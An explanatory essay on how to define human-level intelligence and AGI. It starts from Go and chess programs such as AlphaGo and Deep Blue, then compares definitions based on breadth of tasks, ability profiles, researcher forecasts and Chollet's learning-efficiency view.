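# Defining human-level intelligence when machines already beat people at Go

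## What a Go program does, and why "human-level" then needs a definition

Human-level intelligence is a disputed idea in artificial intelligence (AI). Roughly, a machine has it if its overall intelligence matches a person's, not just its score on one task. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a machine whose intelligence is not limited to particular tasks, and most people who use it take humans as the measure. Researchers disagree about what either term requires. Some look at the range of tasks a system can do, some at how efficiently it learns new ones or how it handles situations nobody prepared it for, and others think the human level is the wrong measure.

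In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the East Asian game of Go. People had long treated both games as tests of intelligence, yet almost nobody concluded that either machine had human-level intelligence. If they were right not to, a person must have something that a Go program lacks, and a usable definition has to specify what that is.

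### The game and the matches

In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a 19 × 19 grid. The aim is to enclose territory. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, describe the player as constantly weighing local safety against the rest of the board. The player has to judge whether a group is safe from capture, and whether to defend it with another move or give it up to gain influence elsewhere.

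The rules of Go take a few minutes to learn, but the number of possible games is enormous. An empty board has 361 intersections, so the first two moves can be played in 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways, compared with 400 in chess. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, too many for any computer to work through.

Chess programs dealt with a smaller version of this difficulty by combining two functions, as *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains. A search function looks ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. A procedure called minimax then works back from the scores to the best first move, on the assumption that each side will pick its best reply. Deep Blue played this way, examining about 200 million positions a second, and won its six-game match by 3½ to 2½.

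The approach that worked for chess did not work for Go. A chess program can get a fair first estimate of a position by counting the pieces, but in Go every stone is worth the same and its usefulness depends on its surroundings, sometimes including stones on the other side of the board. Programmers never managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. From 2006 they could partly work around this with Monte Carlo Tree Search, which samples lines of play, with some randomness, instead of trying every move. It made Go programs much stronger, but they still could not match champions. Plaat recalls that before AlphaGo, programs had been stuck at around strong amateur level for years, and experts thought even grandmaster strength was at least a decade away.

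AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. In May 2017, a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in China.

### How the programs choose a move

AlphaGo kept the old division between looking ahead and judging positions, but it learned from examples how to judge positions. It did this with neural networks, which are large mathematical functions containing millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. One of them, the policy network, takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in records of online games, then improved it through self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. The other, the value network, takes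 a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games and the results of those games.

During a match neither network picks the move alone. The program runs a large number of simulations, each of which starts at the current position and goes down one line of play. At every step it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

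Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second adds a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

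Suppose c is 1 and the search has spent 100 visits on a position, 60 of them on a move with probability 0.4. That move's bonus is now 0.4 × 10 / 61, or about 0.07. An untried move with probability 0.01 has a bonus of 0.1, so the search will try it unless the first move's average result is clearly better than the untried move's starting estimate. The search therefore spends most of its effort on a few moves but still tries some unlikely ones.

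When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network scores it, and the program includes that score in the average for each move that led there. The 2016 version combined this score with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. After the simulations, the program plays the move it visited most.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games. A single network now did both jobs, and it began with random settings, so that its first games were close to nonsense. For each position in a self-play game the program ran a search and recorded what share of the visits each move received. At the end it recorded who had won. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

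(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. In the first part z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's forecast of it; the second part shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach the visit shares π that the search produced. The reason this works is that search plus network plays better than the network alone. The network therefore imitates a player somewhat stronger than itself, the improved network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

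AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, applied the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Cerioli and colleagues write that these successors mastered Go without human knowledge. The programs used no human games or strategy, but DeepMind's programmers built in the rules, because the search needs them to work out which position follows from each move it tries.

### What the program lacks

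AlphaGo Zero's network has only 363 outputs, one for each of the 361 intersections, one for passing, and one for the expected result. It cannot take in or produce words, so it cannot hold a conversation or explain the rules of Go, even though it never breaks them. It cannot play chess either, because no output corresponds to moving a bishop. DeepMind used the same training procedure for AlphaZero's three games, but it trained a separate network for each, starting from random settings. Each trained player was therefore a narrow system, competent at one task. Lee Sedol, by contrast, could discuss his defeat with reporters, teach the game to a child, or learn a card game that evening.

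A few terms make the contrast easier to state.

- **Skill** is the level of performance on a particular task, however the system came by it.
- **Breadth** is the range of different tasks at which a system is competent.
- **Adaptability** is the capacity to become competent at tasks, or under conditions, for which nobody prepared the system.
- **Priors** are what a system knows or has built in before it meets a task, such as the rules of Go in AlphaGo Zero.
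- **Experience** is the practice or data a system receives on a task, which one can count in games, hours, video frames or actions.
- **Transfer** is the use of what a system learned on one task to do better at another.

In these terms, AlphaGo had enormous skill and almost no breadth, and there was no transfer from AlphaZero's Go player to its chess player. Researchers call skill like AlphaGo's superhuman performance, which means doing better than the best people on a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions matter even within Go, where people have since beaten superhuman programs by steering them into strange positions.

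### Two meanings of "human-level"

The term "human-level" causes much confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean that a machine does as well as people at some task, which we can test with a match or an exam. It can also mean that a machine has intelligence like a person's. Winning a match shows this only if winning requires such intelligence.

When a person plays chess well, it is natural to infer that they are intelligent in general, because they must have learned the game using the same memory, concentration and ability to plan that they use for other things. Early AI researchers made the same inference about machines. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were then building one of the first chess programs, wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In the same period Simon and Newell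 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

The 1958 remark was less careless than it now sounds. The mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated the number of possible chess games at around 10 to the power of 120, so it seemed that a machine would have to judge, as people do, which few moves deserve attention. If that had been the only way to win, a winning machine would have revealed something about human thought. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win by searching more positions in a second than a grandmaster looks at in a lifetime of tournaments. Its basic design, which combines search, evaluation and minimax, was older than the remark, and Plaat traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Plaat wrote such programs as a student and, puzzled that two simple functions could find good moves on their own, asks whether intelligence could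 be so simple.

After the 1997 chess result, people mostly kept inferring intelligence from winning, but now they looked to Go. According to Plaat, Go became the new grand test of intelligence, and when AlphaGo won, audiences wanted researchers to tell them whether computers had finally become intelligent. Plaat claims only that the methods in his book explain one kind of intelligence, the kind that two-person games of strategy need.

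### Does the definition move after every success?

Sceptics who deny that a winning machine is intelligent can be accused of changing their definition after it won. Deni Ellis Béchard describes this charge in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American in November 2025. A friend of his thinks most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of current AI systems humanlike, perhaps superhuman. Béchard also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that whenever a machine does something thought to require real intelligence, people reclassify that ability as merely mechanical so that humanity stays special. Chess had been treated as a sign of thinking, but it mattered much less after Deep Blue won. The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which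 is which, had been the main benchmark since 1950. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, Béchard writes, this barely made the news.

The reply is that chess was a proxy for general intelligence, chosen because it was easier to measure and because people believed that only a generally intelligent player could be good at it. Deep Blue was good at chess and could do nothing else. That is evidence against the belief, and someone who drops the test for this reason has learned from the result. Keeping the test would mean deciding that "intelligent" had always meant "good at chess", which is not what Newell, Shaw and Simon had in mind.

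This reply is right about chess, but not everyone is entitled to use it. People who moved from chess to Go replaced a failed proxy with a harder one of the same type, which failed in the same way nineteen years later. People who cannot say what the proxy stood for can dismiss any success after the event, and Hofstadter's suspicion of them is reasonable. To be entitled to the reply, a person has to say beforehand what would count and why a Go program falls short of it.

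According to Scientific American, the physicist Mark Avrum Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win at chess. It caught on in the 2000s because it directed attention away from games and towards competence across many domains. But a definition can drift upwards, past what "human-level" would naturally mean. Béchard remarks, with some sarcasm, that machines now have to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, which is far more than most people can do.

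Money has also depended on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI reached AGI. A panel of independent experts was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so.

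### How much the wording changes the forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording of a definition matters. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run one since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. The survey used two definitions of machines overtaking people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) arrives when the same holds for every occupation. Respondents were asked, under both definitions, to set aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

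Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* keeps both dates.

The survey's figures put machines doing every occupation better than people 69 years after machines doing every task better. This is very odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks, or is one big task, so machines that do every task better should already do every occupation better, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds as well. They say they do not know the cause, but offer several guesses. Only the question about tasks (HLMI) told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.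 The question about occupations (FAOL) came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or have forecast adoption despite being told not to.

The form of the question, as well as its wording, shifts the answers. Some respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their answers put even odds 17 years away. Others named the probability for a given year, and their answers put even odds 34 years away.

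Researchers answered a newer round of the survey in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces it, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the dates and places its publication in September 2026. The gap between the two forecasts is still longer than most careers, but it has narrowed, and both forecasts are now for earlier dates.

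| Answers from | Every task (HLMI), 50% by | Every occupation (FAOL), 50% by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first two rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. The latest figures deserve some caution as predictions. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among them, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when they were published. None of this explains the gap between the two columns, which has appeared in every round.

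Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, avoids vague terms by attaching a list of tests to each question. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a Turing test by text, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the Atari video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Its question on the "first general AI system" requires a harder, two-hour Turing test, high marks on broad knowledge and programming tests, and the robotic ability to assemble a complicated model car. Forecasters on the site expect the weaker system to arrive first. The delay between the two depends on what each list contains, so a forecaster who thinks robotics is hard will put the second date later, even if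 they expect just as much of machine intelligence in other respects. The Atari test is unusual because it limits how much a system can practice, while a Go program that needed millions of games to become superhuman had no such limit.

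## The view that human-level means competence across the range of human tasks

The simplest explanation for why a Go program falls short of human-level intelligence is that it lacks breadth. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. On this view, a definition of human-level intelligence should measure how many human tasks a system can do and how well it does them.

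The best argument for this view starts from why chess failed as a proxy for general intelligence. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes what psychologists call the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well in one broad area to do well in others. An examiner can therefore test a person on a few things and guess the rest, but this does not work for a machine like Deep Blue. We have to test a machine on writing a letter or planning a holiday to know whether it can do either. Programmers may find a shortcut for any single task, as they did for chess with search, but that shortcut will not help with the others. And if a machine could do nearly everything a person can, it would be hard to say what it still lacked.

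People can also write down a list of tasks before anyone builds the machine, which answers the charge that sceptics change the definition after every success. However, agreeing on which tasks to include is difficult.

### Counting jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. A program that audits accounts and writes code would still fail as a cleaner or a roofer's helper, because those jobs need a body. Nilsson wanted engineers to pass the test with one system that people could teach,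 much as employers train new staff, rather than with a separate machine for each job.

OpenAI's charter also defines the threshold by work, but it requires machines to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work, not just do it acceptably. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. Bankers and software engineers account for a much larger share of wages than of hours, so a machine that replaced them all would come closer to the threshold if it were measured by wages.

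In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that sets out "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) approve of the OpenAI charter's focus on what a system achieves instead of how it works. But they object to its reliance on economic value. Some abilities that we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. Economic value also appears only after deployment, so a capable system might fail the definition because a law or a cautious employer prevented its use. They also doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

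A further problem with counting jobs is that no human being would pass. A good receptionist may be hopeless at programming and too afraid of heights to work as a roofer. Both definitions compare one machine with the whole workforce, so a system could match any particular person's intelligence and still fall far short. That comparison makes sense for predicting what will happen to employment, but it is too demanding as a definition of human-level intelligence.

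### Separating breadth from level

Morris and colleagues classify systems on a grid, with columns for breadth (narrow or general) and rows for performance. Above the first level, they compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The grid leaves out physical tasks but includes the ability to learn new skills.

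| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based language program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
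| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None |

On the grid, DeepMind's progress from AlphaGo to AlphaZero was a move down the narrow column, and further progress at Go would not have moved the program into the general column. The exact rows are less certain, but they don't affect the argument about breadth. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* applies the same thresholds and rates AlphaGo superhuman, while Morris and colleagues put it one level lower and say that their placements are approximate.

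Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that many people now confuse generality with level of ability and use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), George Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's view that generality came much earlier. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, could barely write coherently but were already general. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued on these grounds that AGI had arrived.

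Their claim may sound odd, because predicting the next word is a single task, like playing Go. Agüera y Arcas replies that it is an unusual task, because a model must learn grammar and a great deal about the world to predict text well. Mastering language therefore enables it to do an indefinite range of other tasks. Musser points out that in humans, language is separable from other abilities. Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to speak or understand words but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

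Morris and colleagues accept that breadth is crucial but also require good performance. In their view, a model that writes code or does mathematics but is often wrong does not yet perform those tasks well enough for them to count towards AGI. They classify what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call AGI as "Emerging" and OpenAI's labour-replacing AGI as "Exceptional", three levels higher. Two people who argue about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what the machines can do but mean different levels by "AGI".

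The grid's columns are cruder than its rows. With only two columns, it cannot show that a program that plays three board games is slightly more general than one that plays only Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a graded scale of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and their scale has five levels based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

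A more serious gap is that Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or what proportion of them a system must master. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since we call people generally intelligent even though they fail at some tasks. Without a list of tasks, two researchers can place the same model in different rows, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

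Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote such a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The comparison is with one person, and they explicitly exclude the combined skills of all educated people. They also leave money out of the definition because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. That is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, but it is weaker against the charter's definition because an iPhone does not outperform people at most work.

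The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six that were physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, and made each of the remaining ten worth up to ten points. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how the human abilities map onto the machine ones.

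| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
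| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

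A total of 100 means AGI. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which is the most striking result. GPT-5 had more knowledge of history than most graduates, but it could not retain what a user had told it the week before. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, so that a whole set of documents fits into working memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", and say that this one becomes slow and expensive and does not work for tasks with weeks of accumulated context.

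These figures describe a model from August 2025, which newer ones have long overtaken. There seems to be no official score for any later system, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the 2025 table. The scores also depend on people's judgement, because the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. Its proponents accept that different graders may reach different totals.

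According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, a strength of this approach is that its ten areas come from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing how a favourite system did. The paper also finds that the definition does not specify whether a machine must act on its own or only perform when prompted.

Tests of this type also may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests developed to tell people apart, or to judge whether a person is fit for something, can give misleading results for machines. A written driving test does not check whether the candidate can recognise a pedestrian, because any person who can sit the test can do that. An examiner would have to check this in a machine. The definition partly allows for this problem by including common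 sense and simple perception, which most intelligence tests for adults would take for granted.

### The claim that current models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more generous verdict in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then define general intelligence, in ZDNet Korea's summary, as cognitive ability of sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means covering many domains, which rules out calculators and chess programs. Depth means being very good within each domain rather than having a superficial grasp of it.

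Much of the argument consists in removing requirements. The comment names four things that general intelligence does not need:

- Perfection, since nobody expects every physicist to equal Einstein.
- Universality, since an octopus can move each of its eight arms separately and many insects see light that people cannot, and we do not hold this against people.
- Similarity to humans, since different mechanisms may produce intelligence.
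- Superhuman ability, since no person would meet that standard.

The remaining argument is a cumulative case, like the one we make for other people, usually without noticing. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, where three of the four co-authors work, describes its three tiers of evidence. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third, which hardly any human reaches.

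Chen and colleagues reply to ten objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine bits of their training data without understanding them. They reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems, and that training models on code improves their reasoning in other areas. Another objection is that models lack any picture of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. A current model can tell you that a glass dropped on tiles will break and a pillow will not. They admit that models make things up, but point out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. They also admit that models do not set their own goals, and compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Finally, they argue that intelligence does not require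 a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

Several philosophers were unconvinced. Commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story notices a tension in the reply about bodies. Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, some of which involves controlling a body, so they cannot dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They could answer that moving is not a cognitive task, as Hendrycks, Morris and their co-authors assume, but then the verdict depends on what counts as "cognitive", which is hard to settle for tasks such as catching a ball or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

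In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin objects to every definition based only on performance. In principle, a big enough look-up table could store a good reply to anything anyone might type. It would handle any typed conversation without having any intelligence. Maudlin thinks that we are right to infer intelligence from another person's conversation because we know a human brain produced it, and that we lack this reason with a computer.

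The table is a good counterexample to a strict definition, since it has the performance without the intelligence, but it is less relevant to actual machines. Such a table would not fit in the visible universe, so when a much smaller system correctly answers a wide range of new questions, something other than stored replies has to explain it. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system need not be so big. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

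The weakest part of the comment in *Nature* is the word "sufficient". Chen and colleagues say there is no sharp line and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. The same is true of many useful concepts, such as baldness, which we can recognize without counting hairs. But someone could therefore accept all of their evidence, point to the score of zero for memory storage, and reply that the depth is not yet sufficient.

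### A Go engine and a language model under each definition

The definitions are easier to compare if we apply them to two systems: AlphaZero's Go player and GPT-6 Astra, the language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects Astra's published results, which include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

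| Definition | AlphaZero's Go player | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test (Nilsson) | Fails: almost no jobs consist of playing Go | Fails: it has no body for the physical jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Fails | Unproven: the tests cover only part of paid work |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Not general | Qualifies, as the models of 2023 did |
| Levels grid (Morris and colleagues) | Level 5, narrow | General, at least Level 1; higher level undecided |
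| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 0% | No published score; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | Lacks breadth | Qualifies, if it is as able as the models they discuss |

All six definitions give the same result for the Go program. Its score of 0% on the ten abilities is a safe estimate, because an examiner has to pose the questions in words, pictures or sounds, and the program accepts only board positions. It would not get the point for planning either, although it plans very well at Go.

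More test results would settle only some of the disagreement about the language model. Astra's place on the levels grid is partly a factual question, which we could answer by specifying the tasks and testing skilled adults on them. We can't infer from a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test what percentage of adults the model beats. By contrast, whether a system without a body can have human-level intelligence depends on which definition we choose. The company leaders who said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, or might have, did not say which definition they were using.

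The weight given to each ability can also change whether a system counts as human-level. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) presents a framework for interpreting AI performance that bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability and half on the average of several cognitive domains. A system with full marks in all the cognitive domains and no body would score 0.5. The same system could score 100% on the ten-ability list, which gives physical skills no weight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one of many possible choices.

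### What an average can hide

Even with agreed weights, adding up points lets a system offset a complete failure in one area with strength in others. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for processing speed and zero for memory storage. It earns nine points for speed, and the total does not show that it forgets everything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same criticism of their own total. They say an AI that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

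Fourati proposes to fix this by changing the type of average. If a system's scores on *n* abilities are s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as p nears 0. This is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores.

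A system that scores 90% on all ten abilities has the same arithmetic mean, 90%, as one that scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth. The first system's geometric mean is also 90%, but the second's is zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together and a single zero makes the product zero.

GPT-5's scores show the same pattern, with an arithmetic mean of 57% and a geometric mean of 0. If its memory storage score rose from zero to three out of ten, the geometric mean would jump to about 54%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only to 60%, even though GPT-5 would no longer fail completely at memory storage. The geometric mean is probably too sensitive to zeros, since it ranks GPT-5 no higher than a Go program.

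Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, based on an earlier total score of 58%. The result is above zero only because the calculation replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. Using one hundredth instead, with the final scores, would give about 39%. Because the result depends so heavily on an arbitrary setting, it cannot measure how close a model is to human intelligence. Fourati's preferred measure averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1 and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, but it uses the same replacement for zeros, so it has the same weakness.

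It is better to keep the scores separate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total, and Google DeepMind's more recent proposal is built around profiles. That proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties that overlap with the earlier ten but include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system beats.

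Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. This applies to the amnesiac machine, but it would also apply to most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share must be larger, but it is still well under half. The proposal is also largely untested, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition do not yet exist.

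People with brain injuries make the strict rule harder to defend. In the discussion at Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely damages memory, and does not think such deficits show that someone lacks general intelligence. We would say that a patient who reasons well but cannot form new memories is intelligent and badly disabled. Anyone who treats a zero for memory as disqualifying in a machine needs to explain why it does not disqualify the patient. One possible explanation is that the patient once learned as other people do, but a list of present abilities does not record that history.

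### Breadth that comes from broad training

The other main worry is that a system could acquire breadth one task at a time. Suppose an engineer combines AlphaZero's chess, shogi and Go players in a program that sends each position to the right one. The program is competent at three games, yet nothing in it has become more intelligent. The engineer could keep broadening it by adding a translator, a tax adviser and a thousand other narrow systems.

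A language model does all its tasks with one network, so it is not a bundle in this literal sense. But developers train these models on much of what people have written, including exam papers, computer code and explanations of almost everything. A good result on a familiar type of exam may therefore show how widely the developers trained the model. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, says a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire Internet.

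Chen and colleagues answer that slow learning does not imply less intelligence. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is as good a player as one who took a year. But many of us would consider the extra nine years relevant to which of them was more intelligent.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a stronger reply. They based their 2023 case on models doing things that nobody had directly trained them to do, which a bundle of narrow systems cannot do. Hendrycks and colleagues want testers to check for this by rephrasing questions or substituting similar ones, since companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests. That would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but not one that had practised every type of question on the list.

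Morris and colleagues go further and count learning new skills as essential to generality, because, they say, nobody can prepare a system for every possible use. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks to any benchmark. The engineer's bundle would fail as soon as testers added a task the engineer had not foreseen. But it would fail because it cannot learn, and that would be true even if it could already do a million things.

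## The view that intelligence is the efficiency with which new skills are learned

The engineer's bundle of narrow programs fails because it cannot learn. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, based his definition of intelligence on learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he equates a system's intelligence with its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill it gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. On this view, a Go program that could also drive, translate and fill in tax returns might still have very little intelligence if its developers had prepared it for each of those tasks.

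### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that skill at a fixed task is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like. One way is to build in knowledge. When an engineer works out how to solve a problem and writes the solution as a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet's main example is Deep Blue. Another is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that could solve geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests because its developer had already worked out how to solve them.

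The other way is to supply more training data. This is less obvious, because a program that improves over millions of games seems to do its own learning. Suppose a program stores every situation it meets with a good response, and handles each new situation by repeating the response stored for the most similar one. If someone can generate unlimited examples, as with any video game, the store will eventually contain a close match for almost everything, and the program will play superbly. But the extra examples will not have changed how it handles situations unlike them.

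OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game *Dota 2* and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

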